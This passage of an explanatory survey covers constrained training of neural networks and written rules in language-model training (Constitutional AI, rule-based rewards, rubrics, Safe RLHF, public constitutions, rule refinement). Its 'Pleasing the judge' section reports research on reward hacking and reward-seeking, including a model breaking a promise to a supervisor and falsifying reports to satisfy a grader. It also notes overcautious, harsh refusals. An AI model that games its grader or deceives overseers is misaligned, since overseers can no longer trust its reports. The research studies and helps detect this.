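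| Penalty weight 100 | 0.0034 | 0.108 |
| Equations built in | 0.0000002 | 0.111 |

The built-in equations reduced the violation to almost nothing, with about the same error as the large penalty. However, the unconstrained network fitted the data almost perfectly while violating the equations, which suggests that the data don't quite satisfy them. If so, no method could have had both low error and low violation, and someone would have to find out whether the equations or the data were wrong.

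### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

Without a suitable layer, a developer can still aim for a stated level of compliance. Let $g(\theta)$ be the average probability that the network breaks the rule, and let $\varepsilon$ be the highest acceptable value. The Lagrangian method turns the constraint $g(\theta) \le \varepsilon$ into a contest between the network's numbers $\theta$ and a multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as the penalty weight:

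$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(g(\theta) - \varepsilon\big)$$

Training alternates between an ordinary step on $\theta$ and an update of the multiplier, where $\eta$ is a step size:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(g - \varepsilon)\big)$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\eta = 2$, and $\lambda$ starts at 0:

| Update | Current $g$ | $g - \varepsilon$ | New $\lambda$ |
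|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | $0 + 2 \times 0.20 = 0.40$ |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | $0.40 + 2 \times 0.10 = 0.60$ |
| 3 | 0.03 | −0.02 | $0.60 - 2 \times 0.02 = 0.56$ |

The multiplier $\lambda$ settles only when $g$ equals $\varepsilon$, or when $\lambda$ is 0 and the network meets the limit without a penalty. If $\lambda$ never stops growing, the constraint may be impossible to satisfy. Setting $\eta = 0$ keeps $\lambda$ constant, so a fixed penalty is a special case. Other researchers have used this method to keep language models within safety limits.

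A lender who tolerates ten exceptions can't use that number directly, because a count has no slope. The average probability is only a stand-in for the count. A network that gives every covered application a 40% chance of approval has $g = 0.4$, although it approves none of them if approval requires a probability above 50%.

This is the method that reached the 70% target in the experiment by Ramirez and colleagues described earlier. In almost all the successful runs, the multiplier ended at 1.83, which is between two of their fixed weights. A developer could therefore use one constrained run to find a good weight for later runs on the same problem.

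### Why a fixed weight can miss the target

In the first section, no fixed penalty per violation could select the lender's model B, as a graph of mistakes against violations shows. The straight line from model A (60 mistakes, 30 violations) to model C (75 mistakes, no violations) passes through 70 mistakes at 10 violations. B has 72 mistakes and 10 violations, so it lies just above the line, and at any fixed penalty either A or C has a lower total loss. If B made only 69 mistakes, it would lie below the line, and any penalty between 0.45 and 0.6 mistakes per violation would select it.

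In a convex problem, the curve of best trade-offs never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. If you average the numbers $\theta$ of two models, the loss and the violation of the resulting model are each no higher than the average for the original two. The resulting model is therefore at least as good as the midpoint of the line, and averages in other proportions do the same for the other points on it. So you can reach each trade-off on the curve with some fixed weight, apart from ties. Averaging two neural networks usually gives a useless network, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

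Ramirez and colleagues give a small example in which no fixed penalty weight works. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the solution is $x \approx 0.64$, where the cosine is 0.8. With a fixed weight $c$, the task becomes minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$. This sum is 1 at $x = 0$ and $c$ at $x = \pi/2$, and everywhere in between it is higher than the smaller of these two values. The minimum is therefore always at one of the two ends, either at $x = \pi/2$, which violates the constraint, or at $x = 0$, which makes $\sin x$ smaller than the constraint requires.

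The basic Lagrangian method also fails here, because it oscillates or gets stuck at one end. It found the solution only after Ramirez and colleagues damped the multiplier updates, which adds another setting to tune. The augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared penalty for violations, has the same stabilising effect.

A penalty can also solve the problem if it applies only to the amount above the limit, like the soft constraint in the first section. The objective is $\cos x + c\max(0,\ \sin x - 0.6)$. It equals 0.8 at the right solution and $0.4c$ at $x = \pi/2$, so any weight $c$ above 2 gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues exclude this kind of penalty from their criticism, so their claim is narrower than their paper's title suggests.

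Squaring the excess makes the loss smoother but enforces the limit less exactly, because the penalty is almost zero just past the limit. *PENEX* (2025) notes that a squared penalty reaches the constrained solution only as its weight approaches infinity, and that large weights make training numerically difficult. A common compromise is to start with a small weight and raise it during training. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) reports that, in a test on handwritten digits, raising the weight satisfied many more constraints than keeping it fixed, with a small loss of accuracy.

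### The dispute over penalties and constraints

Fixed penalties remain popular because a developer only has to add one term to the loss and can keep the rest of the training code. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says that algorithms for constrained optimisation are rarely used in network training because constrained problems are much harder.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that constrained training can oscillate or fail, but argue that a fixed penalty only shifts the difficulty to choosing the weight. They also argue that explicit limits make it easier to hold people accountable for relaxing a rule. If a lender raises its limit on violations from 5% to 10%, anyone can see that it has relaxed the rule. Lowering a penalty weight from 3 to 2 may have the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

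They measured the overhead of constrained training at 5.2% per run in one test and 1.6% in another, which is small compared with repeating a run to find a good weight. In one example, a network could use at most half of its connections, and they needed seven training runs to find a weight that came within one percentage point of this limit. However, the second run already met the limit, with 25% of the connections. All seven networks classified at least 99.96% of the training images correctly, so there was little to gain from the last five runs, at least on the training data.

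*Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon, 2026) presents a more serious challenge. It argues that the Lagrangian method shares a weakness with penalties that apply only to violations. Once the network satisfies the constraint at a given point, the penalty there has no slope, and the multiplier for that point falls towards zero. The next training steps can then push the network back over the limit.

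Neural slack variables add a second network that can output only permitted values. Training pulls the two networks' outputs towards each other. Because the outputs never match exactly, some pull remains even after the violations have disappeared.

They tested this on curves that must never fall, much as a lender might want predicted risk never to fall as the loan grows. Each network learned from 100 noisy points, with the constraint applied at 200 positions and checked at 10,000. They repeated the test with 100 random starts:

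| Method | Runs with no violations | Positions in violation | Error on training data | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 24% | 0.078 | 23 |
| Penalty on violations | 2 | 0.6% | 0.092 | 32 |
| Lagrangian | 2 | 2.0% | 0.091 | 29 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 73 | 0.5% | 0.093 | 33 |
| Neural slack variables | 100 | 0% | 0.096 | 45 |
| Network that can only rise | 100 | 0% | 0.085 | 28 |

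The basic Lagrangian method did no better than the penalty and violated the constraint at more positions. This result doesn't directly contradict Ramirez and colleagues, because the penalty in this test applied only to violations and its weight changed during training. It shows that using a constrained method isn't enough to ensure compliance.

The remaining violations were also tiny. With the penalty, the steepest fall in the curve averaged 0.0003, compared with 1.2 without a constraint. Training required the curve to rise by a margin of only one millionth, so a larger margin might have removed many of the violations with little downside. Whether such small violations matter depends on the use. Wiedemann and colleagues work on pricing financial options, where even a slight inconsistency can cause problems for the models that use the prices.

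Of the three methods with the fewest violations, the network whose output can only rise was the fastest and had the lowest error, so a suitable structure is hard to outperform when one exists. The errors are less informative because they were measured on noisy training data, where a lower error can mean that the network has fitted the noise.

Training time seems to be a minor obstacle, even with many constraints. In *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning*, Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues (2026) tested constrained methods on fairness tasks with 90 to 9,900 constraints. Each pass through the data took at most 1.3 times as long as ordinary training with a penalty, and the number of constraints made little difference. Reliability is a bigger problem. The researchers constructed a network with just two adjustable numbers on which their own method and the leading alternatives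 all fail to satisfy the constraint, and can end up arbitrarily far from satisfying it.

Penalties can't guarantee compliance on new cases, as *CG4AI* (2026) points out, and neither can constraints on the training data. A lender that must reject every application a rule covers therefore still needs either a layer that enforces the rule or an override after training.

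## Written rules in the training of language models

A program can use arithmetic to check whether a network approved a loan application with a loan-to-value ratio above 90%, but it can't check a rule such as "don't lecture the user" that way, because no data field records lecturing and two people may disagree about whether a reply does it. Developers therefore write such rules as sentences and have a language model judge whether each reply follows them, which means the judge's errors also affect the training.

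In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several replies to a request (the prompt), each reply receives a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second model that scores replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Written rules can replace some of those human choices or add to the reward.

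### Critique and revision

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human comparisons about harm with 16 written principles, which they called a constitution. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which also helped with harmful requests. The method has five steps:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
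2. The developers draw a principle at random and tell the model to criticise its answer in light of it, then to rewrite the answer. They do this four times.
3. They train a new model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes two answers to each prompt, and a judge model picks the better one according to a randomly drawn principle.
5. A reward model learns from these choices, mixed with human comparisons about helpfulness, and reinforcement learning trains the model from step 3 to score highly.

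The judge gives the probability that one answer is better than the other. If it gives answer A a 70% chance of being better than answer B, the reward model learns to score A about 0.85 above B, because $1/(1+e^{-0.85}) \approx 0.70$. When the judge reasoned in writing first, nearly all its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the trained model's replies became more extreme. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the gap between two scores to at most about 0.4, worked better.

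A principle affects only the rewrites and comparisons for which it happens to be drawn, and a reply that violates it merely tends to score lower, so no principle is a constraint here. The developers also don't set a weight for each principle.

Crowdworkers found the final model less harmful than models trained on human labels about harm, and it almost never gave evasive replies. But the comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer a reasoned reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, while the human labels were collected earlier, without that instruction. Bai and colleagues also found that using more principles didn't raise the harmlessness score of the rewritten answers, and that large models did nearly as well without the written criticism.

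### Rules split into small checks

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harmful. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a more detailed method developed at OpenAI. Its if–then rules match categories of request to types of reply. Some categories call for a brief apology and a refusal. A request for methods of self-harm calls for a refusal that also acknowledges the user's emotional state.

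The developers split each type of reply into yes/no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgemental language". A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and a weighted sum of these probabilities is added to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

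Here is an invented example for a request that the model should refuse, with weights of +2 for refusing, −1.5 for judgemental language and −3 for complying:

| Reply | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Judgemental | Complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Full answer | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0 |

A program fits the weights so that each reply outscores every worse one by at least 1 point, as it does here. But if the reward model gave the full answer a helpfulness score of 7, its total would be 4, and it would outscore the short refusal. The rules are a weighted preference, so a reply that breaks them can still win if it scores well enough on helpfulness.

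Researchers from the team then judged replies from three models without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Replies free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules perform better than human labels if both kinds of error count equally, but a developer who mainly wants to prevent disallowed content would choose the human labels. On 790 unsafe prompts from public chat logs, 99.8% of replies from the model trained with human labels contained no disallowed content, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with the rules and 69.3% for the model trained with helpfulness data only.

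The method needed only 518 hand-labelled replies, which the researchers used to tune the judge's instructions, but it also needed a capable judge. The smallest model they tried classified about 44% of the yes/no statements correctly, and the largest about 94%.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, go further and give each prompt its own checklist, called a rubric, with 7 to 20 criteria. If $c_j$ is 1 when the reply meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

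$$\frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weight is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall such as misinformation. A rubric might have one essential criterion, one important one and one pitfall. A reply that meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall but misses the important point then earns $1.9/2.6 \approx 0.73$. A reply that covers both points but contains misinformation earns $1.7/2.6 \approx 0.65$, only slightly less.

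*V-Rubrics* (2026) describes a stricter version for questions about images, in which a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for everything else. This resembles a hard rule, but the penalty applies only if the judge detects the pitfall, and even then training makes such replies less likely rather than impossible.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This method gives up much of the control that explicit weights offer, because nobody can see how the judge balances the criteria.

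### A limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets a level of compliance that the trained model must reach, whereas Constitutional AI and rule-based rewards do not. Crowdworkers marked each reply as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, and ranked replies separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. A reward model learned the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learned the harm labels. The cost model gives each reply a cost $C$, which is above zero for harmful replies and below zero for safe ones.

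Ideally, every reply would have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every reply a model might write, so the researchers limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_{\theta}\; E[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[C] + d \le 0$$

The number $d$ sets how strict the limit is, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces it with the kind of update described in the previous section. Suppose $d = 0.2$, and out of 100 replies, 90 have a cost of −1 and 10 have a cost of 6. The average cost is −0.3, so the model satisfies the constraint even though one reply in ten is harmful.

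Safe RLHF imposes a constraint in the strict sense, but only on average harm as measured by the cost model. The cost models' safety classifications agreed with human labels in 85% to 96% of cases.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier. This fits Ramirez and colleagues' argument against fixed penalties. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful replies fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. The drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also brought new human labels, and from the second round on, researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful replies.

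The cost model learned from labelled examples, so no written rule entered the training directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses constraints written in plain language to train agents that act in an environment. A language model turns each constraint into a predicted cost, and a multiplier keeps the total cost within a budget. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors to Safe RLHF, including one that replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability.

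### Rules from the public

A constitution is short enough for people outside a company to write. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues asked 1,002 US adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, offensive, irrelevant or incomprehensible statements, which left 275.

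To select among these, a program sorted participants into groups who voted alike and found two. Each statement $s$ received a score equal to the product of the estimated shares of each group $g$ that agreed with it:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_g P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates makes it hard for a large group to outvote a small one. One group was nearly twice the size of the other. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 86% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.665, below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

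About half the ideas appeared in both constitutions. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the chatbot should do than what it shouldn't. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution, keeping the data, settings and random seeds the same. The results were:

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
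|---|---|---|
| Reliance on stereotypes (nine social dimensions) | Lower on all nine | Higher on all nine |
| Accuracy on general knowledge questions | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Accuracy on school mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |

The model with the public constitution relied less on stereotypes, and the drop was comparatively large for disability, which fits the constitution's emphasis on accessibility. Its answers didn't shift toward conservative or liberal views, but they matched every political group's views slightly less, probably because it declined to give opinions more often. Raters found a small difference in harm, but the paper calls the same score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it's unclear which model did better.

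The researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so chance could explain some of these differences. They also did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how well such models follow individual principles. The bias scores show that the model's behaviour differed, but they do not establish that it obeyed the rules people had voted for.

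*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method reduces this problem for groups that the program can identify from their votes, but it would not separately score a small minority whose members vote like everyone else on most statements.

### What happens when someone rewrites the rules

The experiment with the public replaced the whole constitution, but there is also some evidence on smaller revisions. When Bai and colleagues trained their model for too long, it refused harshly and told users they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, although they judged this only by reading replies. *C3AI* cites an earlier study which found that a few general principles about the good of humanity made models fairly harmless,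 while specific principles gave finer control over behaviour.

Rules can also correct for outdated labels. Mu and colleagues added their rules to a reward model trained on old safety labels, which had made a chatbot refuse too many safe requests. The chatbot trained with the added rules was safer and refused 10% fewer safe requests.

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics from different sources, using the same kind of training on medical questions. Rubrics that a language model wrote without help led to a score of 32.0%, compared with 34.8% for rubrics by human experts and 35.9% for rubrics that a language model wrote with access to a good reference answer. Knowing what a good answer contains therefore seems to matter more than who writes the rubric. A judge that compared replies directly with the reference answer, without any rubric, led to 31.7%, so the rubrics written without help added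 almost nothing.

A rubric can also become less useful during training. The usual training method compares several replies to the same prompt, so a criterion that all of them meet adds the same amount to each reward and no longer affects what the model learns. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria as training proceeds by comparing replies from the current model with those from a reference model. They report improvements of up to 8% over fixed rubrics.

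Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, a study with co-authors from Alibaba's Qwen unit, revise only the criteria that every current reply fully meets. A language model replaces these with checks for remaining differences in quality, and the other criteria stay the same. They tested this on writing video scripts, with four training runs per method:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.7 |
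| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 72.0 |
| New criteria reward a desired quality | 74.0 |
| New criteria penalise a flaw seen in current replies | 75.8 |
| Fixed rubric shared by all prompts | 72.8 |
| Shared rubric, revised from time to time | 73.9 |
| Two earlier revision methods | 70.4 and 71.6 |

Revising the rubrics improved results by up to 3.8 points, but the two earlier revision methods did worse than leaving the rubrics unchanged. Tian and colleagues point out that a revision can discard criteria that still distinguish good replies from bad ones. They adapted the earlier methods to this task, so those methods may do better elsewhere. The language model that revised the rubrics also graded the final scripts, but it used twelve separate criteria that never changed. Blind human comparisons also supported the gains.

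### Pleasing the judge

All these scores depend on a judge, and the main objection to judged rules is that training may teach a model to please the judge instead of following the rule. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

$$\text{judge's score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

The bias might favor long or flattering replies. Training raises the total, which it can do by increasing the bias term while the quality stays the same.

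Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a judge wrongly marks criteria as met during training. They trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge. Among the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, they calculated the share that three leading models all rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting a reply that met only half of a two-part criterion.

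A better judge therefore helps a great deal, but it can't make up for an incomplete rubric. In medicine, the three checkers preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they compared replies without it. The trained model's replies were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for containing something, and only about 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong, which may be why criteria aimed at observed flaws worked best in the study by Tian and colleagues.

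A deeper version of the objection is that the model may have learned to aim for reward rather than for what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

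To distinguish the two, the researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

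| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents. The drop to 9% is therefore the striking result, and it happened even though the documents said the company's leaders preferred finishing the task. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. In tests of coding style, the grader's influence also grew during training, while the balance between users, company leaders and the law changed little. This contrast makes it less likely that later versions simply learned more from the documents.

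The study covers one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and these versions of o3 had received no safety training. It therefore doesn't show that training on a constitution or a rubric makes models reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that an authority they didn't test, such as OpenAI's published Model Spec, might influence a model more than the grader does.

Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 shows signs of the same tendency. According to Højmark and colleagues, it describes early versions of the model that speculated about what a grader would check. A monitor of the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

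Defenders of written rules can reply that human feedback has the same weakness. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies, so the model became evasive. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that anyone can read a constitution and argue for a change, whereas tens of thousands of labels are too many to read in search of such a fault.

Developers can also look for the problem during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends scoring replies to unfamiliar prompts with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. If the training judge's scores keep rising faster than the other's, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They measured how far the probability the model assigns to its own rubric-guided answers drops when the rubric is removed. In all four of their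 main runs, this drop was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the three checkers' scores peaked, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

These remedies address a judge's mistakes, but a reward-seeking model would get the highest score even from a perfect judge, so training would have nothing to correct. Inoculation prompting, a partial remedy, makes the training instructions match what the grader actually rewards, so the model no longer has to violate them to score well. Højmark and colleagues note that models trained this way can still generalise badly.

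Reward-seeking also makes it harder to tell whether a revised rule has worked. The model may follow the new wording only when it expects to be graded, and it would still pass an ordinary test. Højmark and colleagues suggest repeating their measurement throughout training, because a sudden rise in the grader's influence could be a sign that developers are rewarding something they didn't intend.

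## Letting the data correct the rules

When a rule is wrong, somebody usually has to notice and know how to fix it. With enough labelled cases, an optimiser can do part of this by changing the rule while it trains the model.

Suppose a loan officer supplies the rule "reject if the loan exceeds 2.5 times income", but the lender's records follow a limit of 3.5. In the linear classifier with soft rules, slack variables let training break this rule for a penalty. A high penalty makes the classifier reject many applications that the lender approved, while a low one lets it ignore the rule, discarding the officer's correct belief that income matters along with the wrong number. Maclin, Wild and colleagues (2007), in *Refining Rules Incorporated into Knowledge-Based Support Vector Learners Via Successive Linear Programming*, point out that slack variables generally lead to a model about as good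 as one trained without the rule. Yang, Shao and colleagues report that inaccurate logical rules can even make a system that combines learning with reasoning less accurate than one that uses only raw data.

### Moving a threshold

Maclin and colleagues let training move the rule's thresholds. Let $d$ be the list of thresholds, which was $b$ in the earlier section on linear classifiers. The method subtracts a correction $\delta$ from it:

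$$Bx \le d - \delta \;\Longrightarrow\; w'x \ge \gamma + 1$$

For the rule "age ≥ 60 implies positive", the condition in the required form is $-\text{age} \le -60$. With $\delta = 5$ it becomes $-\text{age} \le -65$, so the rule now applies from age 65. A positive correction makes the rule apply to a narrower range of ages, and a negative one widens the range.

The optimisation keeps the old terms for errors on the data and for the size of the weights. It also keeps the two kinds of slack on the rule, here $r$ and $\zeta$, and adds a charge for every change to a threshold:

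$$\min\; (\text{data errors and weights}) + \mu_1 \sum_j r_j + \mu_2\,\zeta + \rho \sum_j |\delta_j|$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad -r \le B'u + w \le r, \qquad (d-\delta)'u + \gamma + 1 \le \zeta, \qquad u \ge 0, \quad \zeta \ge 0$$

(The symbol $\rho$ now stands for a penalty weight, not a slack variable.)

A classifier with $w = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 5.5$ gives a 60-year-old a score of 6, but the rule requires 6.5. If the rule stays the same, the slack $\zeta$ is 0.5, which adds a penalty of $0.5\mu_2$. Moving the age limit to 65 removes the slack, because a 65-year-old scores 6.5, but adds a penalty of $5\rho$. For this classifier, changing the rule gives a smaller penalty if $\rho$ is less than a tenth of $\mu_2$.

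The penalty also depends on each feature's units. Moving an income threshold by €1,000 adds a penalty of $1{,}000\rho$, while moving an age limit by five years adds only $5\rho$, so developers need to put the features on a common scale first.

### Two linear programs in turn

The constraint now contains the product of $\delta$ and $u$, and both are unknown, so a linear-programming solver can't handle it directly. The problem is bilinear, which means that it becomes linear as soon as one of the two is fixed. Maclin and colleagues therefore alternate:

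1. Start with the user's rule, so $\delta = 0$.
2. Hold $\delta$ fixed and solve a linear program for everything else, including $u$.
3. Hold $u$ fixed and solve a linear program for everything else, including $\delta$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $\delta$ hardly changes.

If the corrected conditions ever contradict each other, so that no case could satisfy them, the procedure stops and reports failure.

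Each linear program could return the previous solution, so the objective never rises, and because it can't fall below zero, its values converge. Maclin and colleagues also prove that the classifier's final weights and threshold are the best for the final version of the rule, and that the classifier obeys this version up to any remaining slack.

They call this a local minimum property, but it doesn't show that the correction is the best one, even among similar corrections. *Disciplined Biconvex Programming* (Zhu and Boedecker, 2025) discusses the wider class of problems that become convex when either of two groups of variables is fixed. Alternating methods find points where changing either group alone can't lower the cost. Suppose the cost is $1 - xy$, with $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1. At $x = y = 0$, changing either number alone leaves the cost at 1, so the alternation can stop there, even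 though raising both to 1 would lower the cost to 0. Zhu and Boedecker add that such solutions are often good enough in practice.

Something similar can happen to a rule. If step 2 sets an entry of $u$ to zero, the matching correction drops out of the constraint, so making it in step 3 would add a penalty without any benefit. If step 2 sets every entry to zero at the start, the thresholds stay at the user's values and the procedure ends, even if a different threshold would have made the rule useful.

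### Recovering a known error

Maclin and colleagues first tested the method on artificial cases with ten features, each a random number between 0 and 1. Only two features mattered, and a case was positive if $3f_1 - 4f_2 + 0.5 > 0$. One version of the user rule stated this condition exactly. The bad version predicted the positive label whenever the same expression was at least −1, so its threshold was 1.0 too low. If the features are evenly spread, the bad rule covers about 74% of cases and is wrong about nearly a third of them.

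They trained each method on between 10 and 200 cases, tested it on 1,000 others, and repeated the whole procedure 20 times. With the bad rule, the results depended on what training could do with it:

- When training had to use the rule as written, the classifier did worse than one without any rule, significantly so from 100 training cases onwards.
- When training could ignore the rule, the classifier only matched the one without a rule.
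- When training could correct the threshold, the classifier soon did as well as classifiers that had started from the correct rule.

The average correction also quickly approached 1, with little variation between runs. A user could therefore have seen from the correction what was wrong with the rule.

The set-up suits the method because the bad rule used the right features in the right proportions, and only the number that training could change was wrong. The labels also contained no errors, although the researchers say that results with noise were similar but training converged more slowly.

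### DNA sequences

A harder test used the same 106 DNA sequences as the earlier experiments, half of them promoters. Maclin and colleagues merged the biologists' rules into one, which predicts a promoter if a sequence has at least 5 of 7 expected letters in one region and at least 4 of 8 in another. They made a poor version by lowering both thresholds to 2. If all four DNA letters are equally common, about 49% of random sequences satisfy the poor rule, compared with about 0.4% for the original.

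In 20 repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, the classifier did very badly when it had to follow the poor rule. When it could ignore the rule, it performed like a classifier without one. Correcting the poor rule gave the lowest average error, slightly below that of the classifiers with the original rule, though that difference was not statistically significant.

The corrections differed from run to run. In about 60% of cases, training raised both thresholds, apparently by 2 to 3 letters each, which would bring them close to their original values. (The paper's wording could also mean that they ended up between 2 and 3.) In the rest, training left one threshold at 2 and raised the other so far that few sequences satisfied it. Maclin and colleagues suggest that a good rule might concentrate on one region and be lenient about the other. But a biologist who saw only one run could have concluded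 either that both thresholds were too low or that the rule should concentrate on one region, so a correction that improves accuracy does not necessarily identify what was wrong with the rule.

The method also takes longer, since the time grows with the number of alternations, and developers have to tune an additional setting, $\rho$. It can't add a feature that the rule doesn't mention.

### Changing the conditions themselves

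Moving thresholds can't repair every rule. In an example from Kunapuli and colleagues, a case is positive if its two features add up to more than 2. The user's rule predicts positive whenever both features are at least 0, so it is wrong about (0.5, 0.5). Moving both thresholds to 1 removes all such errors, but then the rule no longer covers (3, 0), which is positive. The true boundary is slanted, so the rule's boundaries, which run parallel to the axes, need to rotate as well as shift.

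Kunapuli and colleagues therefore correct the matrix $B$ too:

$$(B - F)x \le d - \delta \;\Longrightarrow\; w'x \ge \gamma + 1$$

They penalize every entry of $F$ in the same way as $\delta$. In their example, training rotates the boundaries so that the rule covers as much of the correct side as possible. A rule that previously had no effect can then become useful, because it can grow until it touches the edge of the classifier's margin.

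The extra freedom makes the rule harder to read. A condition on one feature has zeros in $B$ for all the others, and $F$ can replace any of those zeros, so "Age ≥ 31" could become a condition on a weighted sum of age, blood pressure and glucose. For a rule with two conditions in a table with eight features, the older method has 2 possible corrections and the new one has 18.

There are two solvers. One alternates between linear programs as before. The other updates the rule and $u$ together, using the identity

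$$rs = \tfrac14 (r+s)^2 - \tfrac14 (r-s)^2$$

which splits a product into a part that curves upwards and a part that curves downwards. In each constraint, the solver replaces the part with the unhelpful curvature by its tangent at the current solution. The result is a convex problem, and any solution to it also satisfies the original constraints. The solver then takes a new tangent and repeats. Kunapuli and colleagues cite a proof that this converges to a local minimum under certain technical conditions, which is a stronger guarantee than the alternation offers but still not a global one.

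### Diabetes and a computer game

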